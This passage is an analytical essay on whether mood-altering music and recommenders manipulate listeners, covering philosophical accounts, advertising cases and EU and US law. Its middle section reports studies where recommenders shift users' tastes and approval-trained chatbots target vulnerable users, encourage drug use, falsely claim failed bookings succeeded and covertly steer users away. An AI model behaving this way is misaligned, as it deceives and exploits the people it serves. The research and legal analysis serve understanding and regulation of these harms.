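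The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is hard to say exactly what a company must reveal for its influence not to be hidden. Few smokers know the psychology behind the warning pictures on cigarette packets. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers don't need to, because they can guess roughly why the pictures are there. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures in order to turn smokers into drinkers, that guess would be wrong and the influence would be hidden. By this standard, listeners don't need to know how tempo affects arousal, but they do need a roughly correct idea of what the music is for.

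Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, a father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, a marketing expert nearing 30 sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows exactly why, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

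Susser and colleagues discuss a father who guilt-trips his daughter, and deny that this is manipulation. They argue that if she can't resist, he has coerced her, and if she can, she has acted on a bad reason. This argument works less well for music, because people can weigh a temptation they notice against other considerations, but they can't weigh a fast beat in the same way. A gambler who knows that fast music speeds up betting may still bet faster, unless the knowledge prompts them to leave or set a limit.

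Klenk instead defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method. Manipulators try to make someone do, think or feel something, and don't care whether their method shows that person any reason for it. Klenk first called this "carelessness", then renamed it "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation* because the first word made people picture someone lazy rather than scheming. His example is the meditation app Headspace. Its reminders are not manipulative if the designers send them because they help users see why they might want to meditate, but they are if the designers would send them even without that benefit, to keep people using the app.

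Klenk also thinks the hidden-influence account puts too much weight on the victim. If a buyer sees through a salesman's trick, the account implies no manipulation took place, and governments might conclude they should educate buyers instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person would expect to manipulate people, even if they fail.

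AI researchers have not settled the dispute either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as often covert, but not always.

### Applying the accounts to the four cases

Neither account was written about background music, so these verdicts are inferences from the definitions:

| Case | Who sets the target | Hidden influence? | Indifferent to reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
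| App calms a listener who asked | The listener | No | Yes, but probably harmless |
| Shop raises spending | The shop | Depends on what shoppers can guess | Yes |
| Employer raises output | The employer | Not if workers know why it plays | Yes |
| Platform raises listening time | The platform | Yes, if listeners think it has another purpose | Yes |

Klenk's definition covers even the calming app, which slows the music because this lowers arousal, whether or not it also shows the listener any reason to be calm. Klenk accepts that the definition is broad and says manipulation is often permissible, for example when parents deal with young children. But because the definition covers all four cases, listeners can't use it to decide which of them to object to.

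Consent distinguishes the cases better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that influence is persuasion if people know about it and meaningfully agree to it. For example, someone might ask a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. The anxious listener has made a similar request, but agreed only to the purpose they knew about. The two versions of the app described earlier, one maximising calm and the other listening time, play identical music for the first ten minutes. If both are labelled "Calm", only the second has a hidden purpose.

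Shop music is a hard case for the hidden-influence account. Shoppers can hear the music and know that shops want to sell them things, so many could guess why slow music is playing. Fewer would guess that accordion music was there to sell Bordeaux, and few of the wine buyers in the Leicester experiment said it had influenced them. A sign explaining the music's purpose would satisfy Susser and colleagues but not Klenk, because the shop would still be choosing music for its effect on sales, whatever reasons customers had to buy.

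Susser and colleagues' discussion of the taxi company Uber helps in judging the employer's case. Uber's app lined up each driver's next passenger before the current trip ended. This pressured drivers to continue, but they could see what was happening, so Susser and colleagues don't think it was clearly manipulative. They reach a similar conclusion about messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!", which used drivers' attachment to arbitrary goals to keep them on the road. They would worry more if Uber secretly timed these messages for when a driver had bills to pay.

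Music played to a whole warehouse resembles the automatic queue, provided the staff know its purpose. A headset that detects when one tired packer is about to take a break and plays something rousing to prevent it is closer to the message about bills. Personalisation therefore matters morally, even if it adds little to the average effect, because it lets an employer act on one person's weakness at a particular moment.

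Workers who know about the music but can't turn it off may object to their lack of control rather than to any secrecy. Carroll, Chan and colleagues classify influence that people know about but don't agree to as coercion. That term seems too strong for a playlist, which doesn't remove a worker's choices the way a threat does, but disclosure alone would not give workers any control over the music.

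### Manipulation that nobody planned

Susser and colleagues say that influence counts as manipulation only if someone intends to hide it. This definition fits a salesman who deliberately hides his tactics, but it fits poorly when an optimiser finds a manipulative method that nobody at the company thought of.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) define a system as having an incentive to change people if changing them would raise its reward. Suppose sad songs tonight make a listener lonelier, and lonely people listen for longer tomorrow. A system rewarded for total listening time over several weeks then has more incentive to make people lonely than one rewarded only for the current session. A system with this incentive won't necessarily act on it, since it may have too little data to learn that loneliness increases listening.

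The main experiments on this used simulated people rather than real users, and did not involve music. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated people whose tastes changed in response to what a recommender showed them. People with certain tastes chose more predictably, so the recommender could engage them more easily. One version of the recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another maximised long-term engagement. A third also maximised long-term engagement, but with a penalty for pushing people's tastes away from where they started or from where random recommendations would have taken them.

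| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by changing what people wanted. What they ended up choosing had about zero value by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company paid by the hour of attention might be unwilling to accept.

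Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-term recommender would benefit from changing people's tastes, and they acknowledge that not all real settings are like this. The experiment therefore shows that the problem can arise but doesn't measure how often. It is also unclear which changes are bad, since a listener who comes to love jazz through recommendations may be glad of the change.

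In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that chatbots optimised for user approval can also learn to single out vulnerable people. They trained chatbots on approval from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. In one test, only 2% of users rewarded this encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from what they said about themselves, and encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice.

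Nobody told the chatbot to look for vulnerable people. Encouraging everyone would have pleased the vulnerable 2% of users and annoyed the other 98%, while discouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the 2%. The chatbot could get the highest score only by treating the two groups differently, as personalisation normally does.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Mixing safety examples into the training also did little to prevent the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. In a separate test, a chatbot learned to claim falsely that it had made a booking when the booking tool had failed. When the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

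Williams and colleagues used language models to simulate users, and real people might notice or complain more. A wordless track also can't give advice about drugs. But music could produce a similar pattern. Suppose an app keeps 2% of its users listening for an extra hour at bedtime and leaves them 16 points less calm on the earlier 0–100 scale. Average listening time rises by 1.2 minutes, while average calm falls by only 0.32 points (d = 0.016). By the earlier rule, an auditor would need about 62,500 people in each group to detect the fall in calm, unless they knew which users to examine.

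It is hard to say who would be manipulating these listeners, because the company wanted more listening time but may not have intended to hide anything or keep anyone awake. Under Klenk's account, such intent doesn't matter, because a company that chooses music by listening time is already indifferent to listeners' reasons. In *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age*, Klenk warns that generative AI increases the risk of such "unwitting manipulation".

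The philosopher Marcia Baron takes a position between these two. As Carroll and colleagues describe it in the 2023 paper, a manipulator need only intend to achieve an aim and be reckless about how they do so. This seems fair, because it would excuse a company that could not have foreseen the problem, but not one that was warned and left the system running. Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a service next month, and designing the recommender to take their answers into account. A streaming service could easily ask this, but would have a financial reason to ignore people who wanted to spend less time on it.

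### What companies have offered advertisers

In 2017 *The Australian* obtained a confidential 23-page document from Facebook's Australian office. Facebook confirmed it was real, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017). It reportedly described how the company could tell from posts, pictures and other activity when users as young as 14 felt "worthless" or "insecure", and how advertisers could reach them at "moments when young people need a confidence boost". According to SFist (2017), the document was part of a pitch to a major Australian bank.

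Facebook said the reports were misleading and that the analysis was meant to show marketers how people expressed themselves, not to target adverts. Susser and colleagues say the practice the reports described would be manipulative "beyond any doubt", because it would secretly target individuals and exploit their insecurity. They leave open whether Facebook did it.

In 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told the US Senate that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers were depressed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. She suggested that if a girl deleted a selfie, an advertiser might see a good moment to sell her a beauty product. This is one person's account, and neither it nor the document shows how much the targeting increased teenagers' purchases.

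Music services have sold advertisers access to listeners' moods more openly. In 2015 Spotify began letting advertisers choose listeners by playlist, including Chill, Workout, Romance and Sleep. Engadget's *Spotify ads cater to the mood of your music* (2015) reports that 41 of Spotify's 100 most popular playlists were for a particular context or mood. In its announcement, quoted in TechRadar's *Spotify ads will soon match your music mood*, Spotify also offered advertisers data on "moods and need states". According to Pelly's *Big Mood Machine*, Spotify has shared mood data directly with the world's largest advertising firms since 2016.

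Quartz reports that advertisers could learn when someone had stopped exercising and target them with adverts. *Spotify wants to understand your body on music* (Hu, 2023) describes a Spotify study in which 426 volunteers wore a sweat sensor on their palm while listening over 40 days. The study was partly intended to help advertisers.

In all these examples, Spotify matched adverts to the listener's existing mood or activity. None shows the company choosing music to create a mood that advertisers wanted. But a service that sells adverts by mood and also picks the songs would gain from moving people into the moods that sell best. It may also prefer them not to relax too much, because people who put down their phones and fall asleep won't see adverts. Fortune (2025) describes Spotify promoting the time that people spend looking at its app.

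*How do you solve a problem like Alexa?* (Atabey, Schafer and Urquhart, 2023), a legal critique of the EU's then-proposed AI law, describes an Amazon patent for inferring emotions such as sadness, stress and boredom from features of a person's voice, including pitch. The system could then select audio, including adverts, to suit that person's situation.

Atabey and colleagues imagine a family argument in which Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, plays Mozart to an angry father, gloomy Austrian pop to his teenage daughter and a song from *The Sound of Music* to a frightened four-year-old. The family calms down, and nobody seems worse off. But the same system could play cheerful music to make the father more optimistic about his finances when he is considering a purchase, or patriotic songs before an election.

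These are thought experiments. Amazon may not be using the idea, just as Spotify may not be using its patent, and Atabey and colleagues did not test whether it would work. The evidence on shops gives little reason to expect a song to change many purchases, and the election example is even more speculative. Consent is also a problem in the home example, because the father may have turned the feature on without asking his daughter, and a four-year-old can't meaningfully agree to it.

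### Do small effects do much harm?

One objection is that music's effects on behaviour are too small to worry about. For example, no listener would notice a shift of d = 0.05.

Over a large population, though, such a shift could still change many decisions. Suppose that people's tendency to buy something on impulse today follows a bell curve, and that the 5% with the strongest tendency do so. The cut-off is then 1.645 standard deviations above the average. If music raises everyone's tendency by 0.05, the cut-off is only 1.595 above the new average, and about 5.5% of people buy. Among 100 million listeners, that is over 500,000 more buyers. The table gives rounded figures for other effects, and for something that only one person in 1,000 would otherwise do:

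| Effect (d) | Extra people if 5% would do it anyway | Extra people if 0.1% would |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 210,000 | 7,000 |
| 0.05 | 540,000 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 million | 93,000 |

An effect of d = 0.05 adds fewer people to the rarer behaviour than to the impulse purchase, but it causes a larger proportional increase, about 18% compared with 11%. This matters if the rare behaviour is something like gambling away a month's rent.

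The calculation also assumes that everyone shifts by the same amount. An average shift of 0.05 standard deviations could instead mean that 5% of listeners shift by a full standard deviation and the rest don't shift. About 26% of those 5 million people would then buy, instead of 5%, adding just over a million buyers. So a system that found the most susceptible people, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did, could cause twice as many extra purchases with the same average effect.

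These figures are easy to exaggerate, however. Nobody has shown that a streaming service can shift its whole audience's spending by 0.05, and the effect may last only while the music is playing. Spotify users listened for an average of nearly 2.5 hours a day in 2015, according to Engadget, or about 16% of a 16-hour waking day. If people were equally likely to buy at any waking moment, and music had no effect once it stopped, the number of extra buyers would fall from 540,000 to about 85,000. Listeners can also skip a track, close the app or delay a purchase. Some of the extra buyers may only have bought something sooner than they otherwise would have.

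The extra behaviour might also be good for people. If the music encouraged running instead of shopping, the same calculation would give 540,000 more people going for a run. The calculation estimates how many people act differently, but not whether they are better off or would have agreed to the influence.

Even if the purchases were clearly harmful, it would be almost impossible to identify the victims. About 5.5 million people would buy, and a randomised trial could show that the music had caused about 540,000 of those purchases, but neither the buyers nor the company could tell which ones. This is a good reason to judge the practice itself, as Susser and colleagues do, instead of waiting for someone to prove that it manipulated them.

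## Which laws limit media that alters mood?

Neither American nor EU law stops companies from using music to change people's moods. Some laws ban particular methods, such as messages too faint to notice, even when they have no effect. Others apply only if the influence is likely to cause harm, so they can allow manipulation that works but does little harm.

### Radio on the streetcar

In March 1948 Capital Transit, the private company that ran most of Washington's streetcars and buses, began trying out radio on its passengers. By October 1949 it had loudspeakers in 212 vehicles, all tuned to one station whose programmes were about 90% music, 5% announcements and 5% advertising. A separate company supplied the equipment and paid Capital Transit $6 a month per vehicle, or about $15,000 a year. The D.C. Circuit's *Pollak et al. v. Public Utilities Commission of the District of Columbia* (1951)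 notes that the station advertised the arrangement as "delivering a guaranteed audience".

After some passengers protested, the city's utilities regulator held hearings. One objection was that the radio would lead to "thought control". The regulator let the radio continue, partly because drivers thought music kept passengers "in a better mood". It also relied on a survey in which 76.3% of passengers were in favour and 6.6% were not. More than half of the 6.6% said they would accept the majority's wishes, which left 3% firmly opposed. But the interviewers spoke only to people aboard vehicles with radios, so they missed anyone who had started walking to avoid the radio.

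Two passengers, Pollak and Martin, went to court over radio broadcasts on streetcars. The appeals court agreed that the advertisements and announcements deprived objecting passengers of their liberty, but did not decide whether occasional music alone would do so. In *Public Utilities Commission v. Pollak* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling. It found no evidence that the radio seriously interfered with conversation or carried objectionable propaganda. It also held that people have less privacy on a streetcar than at home, and that one objector can't override the other passengers and the regulator. Its decision that the mixture of music and advertising was lawful meant that music alone was lawful too.

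Justice Black agreed about the music, but thought that playing news, speeches or propaganda to passengers would violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Justice Frankfurter, who called himself "a victim of the practice", took no part because he worried that unconscious feelings might affect his judgement.

Justice Douglas dissented, arguing that someone who dislikes a programme in a restaurant can leave, but that streetcar passengers are a captive audience because many of them have no other way to get to work. He accepted that the radio's current purpose was harmless, but worried that a government that could make people listen to music could later make them listen to politics. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment Encyclopedia, courts and scholars have cited the case as much for his dissent as for the majority opinion.

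*Pollak* offers little help to people who object to music in a shop or warehouse. The constitutional rights in the case restrict the federal government, not private companies, and the court considered them only because a federally authorised regulator had approved the radio. Douglas's argument about captive passengers wouldn't help most shoppers, since they can leave. A warehouse packer who would lose a day's pay by leaving is more like those passengers, but usually works for a private company, which these rights don't restrict.

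The regulator also counted the music's effect on mood in its favour. None of the justices discussed whether a better mood made passengers more receptive to the advertisements that came with the music.

### Hidden messages in broadcasts

Around Christmas 1973, several American television stations showed a Husker-Du toy advertisement that contained the hidden message "Get it". *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* (Schiller, 2017; originally 1982–83) reports that the company behind it blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house.

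The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, issued a public notice on subliminal techniques on 24 January 1974 after receiving complaints. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subliminal perception* (2025) still refers broadcasters to that notice. In a 2019 manual, the FCC says that broadcasting subliminal material conflicts with a station's duty to serve the public interest "regardless of whether it is effective", because it is designed to deceive.

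The regulator therefore doesn't have to show that the message sold any toys. This rule makes sense for subliminal messages because most of them probably do nothing, so a ban that required proof of an effect would almost never apply. But the policy covers only broadcasters. It did not apply to the "little black box" that played whispered messages about honesty to shoppers, and it does not apply to streaming apps.

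Schiller argues that the government could ban subliminal messages without violating the First Amendment. On this view, the amendment protects speech because people can answer it, and nobody can answer a message they don't know they have received. Schiller greatly overestimates how well such messages work, but the argument doesn't depend on their working.

The same argument can't justify a ban on ordinary background music, because people can hear, discuss and complain about it. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court confirmed that the First Amendment protects music. A US law against mood-altering playlists would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge.

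Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive also bans subliminal techniques in advertising. However, the directive defines audiovisual advertising as images, with or without sound, so it doesn't cover audio-only advertisements between songs on a music service.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act depends much more on harm. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the EU's executive interprets each condition, but they don't bind the courts. They favour a narrow reading of the bans, partly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is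 more.

The ban applies only to AI systems. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, exclude software that only follows rules people have written. An app with a fixed rule to slow its music whenever the listener's pulse rises might therefore be exempt, unlike an app that learns which music changes people's behaviour.

The ban applies only to systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The European Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include sounds that are very quiet or masked by other sounds. But it also says a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works or its effect on their decisions. Read broadly, this could cover accordion music in a wine aisle, which shoppers hear without realising that it affects what they buy.

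The guidelines' examples of purposeful manipulation include background audio that alters people's mood, for instance by making them more anxious, and so influences their behaviour to the point of significant harm. Warning people about the audio would not necessarily make it lawful, because the ban also covers influence that people know about but can't resist. The Act is closer here to Klenk's account of manipulation, which doesn't require secrecy, than to the hidden-influence account.

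The ban does not require a human to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". The European Commission says that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because users respond to them with approval. The chatbot described earlier learned in this way to encourage drug use among vulnerable simulated users. The Commission's guidelines describe a well-being chatbot that is meant to keep people healthy but pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply if the provider had not taken suitable precautions. A musical equivalent would be a running app that learned to keep raising the tempo until people collapsed.

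Incidental manipulation doesn't count if the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. This resembles Baron's view that recklessness is enough for manipulation.

**Distorted behaviour.** The technique must appreciably reduce people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to do so, leading them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. Regulators would normally consider how it affects an average member of the targeted group, which makes small effects on large audiences hard to catch. In the earlier example of 540,000 extra impulse buyers among 100 million listeners, more than 99% of the audience behaved as they would have without the music.

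The European Commission lets regulators consider particular individuals instead of an average person when the average would be misleading, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. This could help if a company's records showed which users it had targeted, but not in the case of the 540,000 buyers, whom nobody can identify.

**Significant harm** can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Regulators should consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, whether it builds up over time, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't count.

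The number of victims matters, but the European Commission says the effect on each person must also be significant. If the 540,000 extra buyers each spent £10, they would spend £5.4 million in total, but few would suffer significant financial harm. The ban therefore does not cover most ordinary commercial influence, even when it is covert and effective.

The guidelines describe a company that secretly infers shoppers' emotions so that it can offer them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. They call this manipulation, but the ban would apply only if significant harm was likely, and paying a bit too much for shoes probably isn't enough.

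There must be a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The harm need not have happened yet, but the company must have been able to foresee it. If a listener becomes depressed because of events in their own life that the company couldn't have known about, the company isn't responsible.

Regulators can use existing research and information about how the system affects people in practice. The research only modestly supports a claim that music caused a harmful decision, because music's effects on behaviour have been small and inconsistent. The company's own experiments would often be the best evidence.

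A system can also fall outside the ban if its users consent. The European Commission gives the example of a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques with its users' free and informed agreement. An app that calms listeners at their request should be lawful for the same reason, even if they couldn't explain how it works.

### A shop, a gambling app and a streaming service

No court has to follow the guidelines, so these verdicts are only inferences from them:

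| Case | Banned technique? | Distorted decisions? | Significant harm? | Banned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop playlist chosen by AI | Possibly | Perhaps for some shoppers | Very unlikely | No |
| Gambling app that adapts its sound | Probably, if it learns to keep people betting | Likely for some players | Plausible for heavy gamblers | Possibly |
| Streaming service that senses mood | Not if it openly matches songs to mood | Unlikely | Unlikely | No, unless it learns something harmful |

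The shop would be legally safe even if its music worked extremely well. If AI had chosen the accordion music in the Leicester wine experiment, and the music really had changed the choice of almost half the buyers, those buyers would still have gone home with a similar bottle at a similar price. A playlist chosen by a person wouldn't count as an AI system.

The gambling app is at more risk because small losses can add up. In the earlier roulette example, faster music cost the player an extra £1.62 an hour on average. For someone who plays four hours a day, that comes to nearly £2,400 a year if the music keeps working, which nobody has tested over that long. But an app that learned to speed up its music for people chasing their losses would be hard to defend. The European Commission also lists altering people's sense of time as a subliminal technique, and a gambling app might well learn to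 do that.

The streaming service closely resembles an example in the European Commission's guidelines, in which an online music platform infers users' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission concludes that this is not reasonably likely to cause significant harm, so the ban doesn't apply.

That platform tracks its listeners' moods and has a safeguard against making them worse, which a service that maximised listening time might lack. The app described earlier kept 2% of its users listening for an extra hour at bedtime and left them less calm. The guidelines mention insomnia as a possible result of addictive design. One late night would not be significant harm, but months of poor sleep might be, especially if the company could see the pattern in its data and did nothing.

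### Children, debt and loneliness

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, but the system doesn't have to use a manipulative technique or impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The European Commission says harm that would be acceptable for most adults may be unacceptable for children and other vulnerable people.

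One of its examples is a game that analyses how each child plays and then offers unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively. If the game's music also adapted to keep children playing, regulators could treat that as part of the same design. Facebook reportedly offered to help advertisers find teenagers who felt worthless and sell them beauty products. The ban could also cover a system that did this, if it used AI and was likely to cause significant harm.

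The list of vulnerabilities leaves out some that matter for music. Severe debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may be lonely. If a service found that sad songs kept lonely people listening, regulators would therefore have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) and show that the service used a banned technique.

### Emotion recognition at work

Employers face a stricter rule under Article 5(1)(f), which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not the system manipulates or harms anyone. A warehouse therefore can't use AI to infer packers' moods from their faces, voices or pulses and choose music to suit, even if the packers would enjoy it.

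The ban still lets a warehouse play the same music to everyone, as Muzak did. The warehouse could probably also adjust the music according to how many parcels each person packs, because EU law defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, and a parcel count isn't biometric. This closed loop would target output directly, without needing to infer how anyone feels.

The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion. A headset that plays rousing music when it detects a packer's fatigue might therefore be lawful under this rule, while one that detects boredom would not be. This distinction is odd, because keeping an exhausted person working seems at least as bad as cheering up a bored one. A sensor that measures pulse and movement may also be unable to tell fatigue from boredom.

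### EU laws that don't require significant harm

A practice lawful under Article 5 may still break other EU laws. The most relevant is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which governs how businesses treat consumers. The European Commission points out that this directive doesn't require significant harm. The test is whether a practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they otherwise wouldn't have taken, and regulators don't need to prove that anyone did.

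"Decision" has a broad meaning here. The EU's Court of Justice has held that it includes deciding to enter a shop, and the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also includes deciding to keep using an online service. If the label on the earlier "Calm" app misleads people into listening for longer, the company could be breaking this law even if nobody suffers serious harm.

An ordinary shop playlist would probably still be lawful. The directive prohibits a practice that changes what people buy only if it is also misleading, aggressive or contrary to the professional care that consumers can reasonably expect, and most people expect shops to play music. The directive doesn't protect packers from their employer, because they are not the employer's customers.

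The Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing dark patterns, or interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce serious risks from their recommendation systems. But the law was written with buttons and menus in mind, and it is unclear whether a change of tempo counts as interface design. An app such as Endel that generates all its own sound probably isn't an online platform, because it doesn't publish material from its users.

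Data protection law is more useful against personalised systems, since they can't work without data about the listener. Companies must have a legal basis for using personal data, explain what they use it for and collect no more than they need. Pulse readings may count as health data, which usually requires explicit consent. A playlist that is the same for every shopper uses no personal data, so these rules don't affect it.

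Companies also can't freely reuse data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. For example, an app that collects a listener's pulse to calm them can't simply start using it to find when they are most likely to buy something. This rule comes close to regulating the app's objective, which the other laws mostly leave to the company. However, the rule could be much harder to enforce if the company states a vague purpose, such as "improving your experience".

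The EU may fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act. The Commission consulted the public in 2025 on dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, which often takes years.

### Unfair and deceptive practices in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 5. The FCC leaves most false advertising to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those of streaming services and apps.

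A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. An app labelled "Calm" but tuned to increase listening time could qualify, as could one that claims without good evidence that its music improves concentration. A company that makes no claims about its music is harder to accuse of deception, though leaving out an important fact can sometimes be deceptive too.

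A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial. The 540,000 extra buyers could therefore matter more under American law than under the AI Act, because the FTC could consider the £5.4 million they spent in total. It would not need to identify the buyers, but it would have to show that the purchases harmed them, since many people are happy with things they buy on impulse.

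The company would reply that listeners could have avoided the injury by turning the music off. This defence is weak if they didn't know the music was affecting them, and stronger if the company had told them. The same policy statement says that emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A service that made its listeners spend more would therefore be easier to challenge than one that only made them sad.

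## What must listeners be told, and does telling them help?

A company that discloses an influence is usually in a stronger legal position than one that hides it. Since August 2026, EU law has required several kinds of notice about AI. Most of these notices cover where media came from or what a system measures, but not how the media is meant to affect people.

### Marks that listeners can't hear

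Article 50 of the AI Act has imposed four duties since 2 August 2026. Companies that break them face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. One duty, to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, mostly concerns chatbots. The others require marks on generated media, labels on deep fakes and notices about emotion recognition.

A company that supplies a music generator must mark its output in a way that software can read. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which don't bind the courts, confirm that this duty covers instrumental music, including pieces that mix AI and human material. The duty doesn't cover systems that only select or rank existing songs. Suno must therefore mark its output, but LUCID doesn't have to mark what its recommender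 selects, even though the recommender is the system that optimises people's moods.

Article 50 requires companies to inform people by the time they are first exposed to the media. For these marks, the European Commission interprets first exposure as the moment someone opens a detection tool to check a piece's origin. So the marks help only listeners who already suspect that AI made the music and care enough to check.

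Live generation may be exempt from marking if people consume the output immediately, nobody stores it or passes it on, marking isn't technically feasible, and listeners know that AI is making it. An app such as Endel might therefore need only a message at the start of each session.

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it normally put two marks on generated audio. The first is a digitally signed note in the file's metadata, which shows if anyone has altered it but disappears if someone strips the metadata. The second is a watermark, an inaudible pattern in the sound itself, which is harder to remove. Signatories must also offer a free detection tool, although smaller companies may charge very heavy users.

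Those tools look for marks, while forensic detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. The code's drafters judged forensic detectors not yet mature enough to meet the law's standards. Deezer's detector seems to be forensic, since it has to recognise tracks that nobody marked.

The European Commission lists 266 organisations that had signed the code by 18 November, including Google and OpenAI but not Suno, Udio, Spotify, Apple or Deezer. Signing is voluntary, but generator companies that don't sign must still mark their output and show regulators that their method is good enough.

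Generators already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. Anything generated before August never needs a mark. At the daily rate given earlier, Deezer would have received almost 11 million fully AI-generated tracks during the four-month extension, and many of them could lawfully be unmarked.

### When is generated music a deep fake?

Article 50 of the AI Act requires deep fakes to carry labels that people can see or hear. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so a realistic but invented singer can count. Content can be a deep fake even if the company didn't intend to deceive anyone.

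One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is AI music that resembles an existing artist's individual style. A meditation app that cloned a well-known teacher's voice would almost certainly be making deep fakes too. A sleep app might also be making them if it generated the sound of a rainforest and presented it as a recording of a real one. A slow synthesiser drone with no named performer probably isn't a deep fake, because it isn't presented as anything else. Much functional music is like this, so it would need only the inaudible mark.

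Bontcheva and colleagues ask for a short spoken disclaimer at the start of the audio if a deep fake isn't part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work. Where appropriate, companies should add reminders at regular intervals, and at least after interruptions such as advertisements. They may use a distinctive sound instead of speech if they teach the public what it means. If the deep fake is part of such a work, a label beside the player is enough.

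It is unclear which rule applies to functional music. The European Commission counts music among artistic works, but also says that works motivated mainly by functional considerations can't be regarded as creative. A sleep track sung by a cloned voice could be classed as either artistic or functional. Its maker would have a strong reason to call it art, because spoken reminders would wake listeners up.

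The duty to label falls on whoever uses the AI system professionally to make the deep fake. A streaming service that only hosts other people's tracks does not have this duty. Nor does a shop that plays them, though a shop that ran its own generator would.

### Notices about emotion recognition

A company that uses an emotion recognition system must tell everyone exposed to it, including children, that it is in use. The European Commission gives the example of a message shown before a computer game starts, telling players that the game records their faces to capture their emotions.

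The first gap is that the AI Act doesn't require the notice to state the system's purpose. Suppose a shop uses cameras to find anxious customers. The notice "This shop uses emotion recognition" would satisfy Article 50 whether the shop then played music to calm them or to make them buy more.

The second gap is that this rule, like the workplace ban, covers only emotions or intentions inferred from biometric data, and a list of songs almost certainly isn't biometric data. A streaming service could infer from someone's listening history that they had been miserable for months, and Article 50 would not require it to tell them. The notice requirement would not apply to LUCID's questions about mood either, though people who answer those at least know what they have revealed.

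Oddly, a service that reads listeners' pulses for only a minute, and inaccurately, may have to notify them, while one with ten years of their listening data doesn't. An app that slows its music when the listener's pulse rises, without estimating emotion, may not have to either.

### What data protection law adds

EU data protection law partly fills both gaps because it requires companies to explain why they use personal data, including listening history and pulse readings. People can also ask for a copy of the data a company holds about them and stop it from using that data for direct marketing.

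However, companies usually put the explanation in a privacy policy, where people can easily miss it. The European Commission says that notices under Article 50 are not clear if they are easy to miss, for example because they are part of terms of use that few people read.

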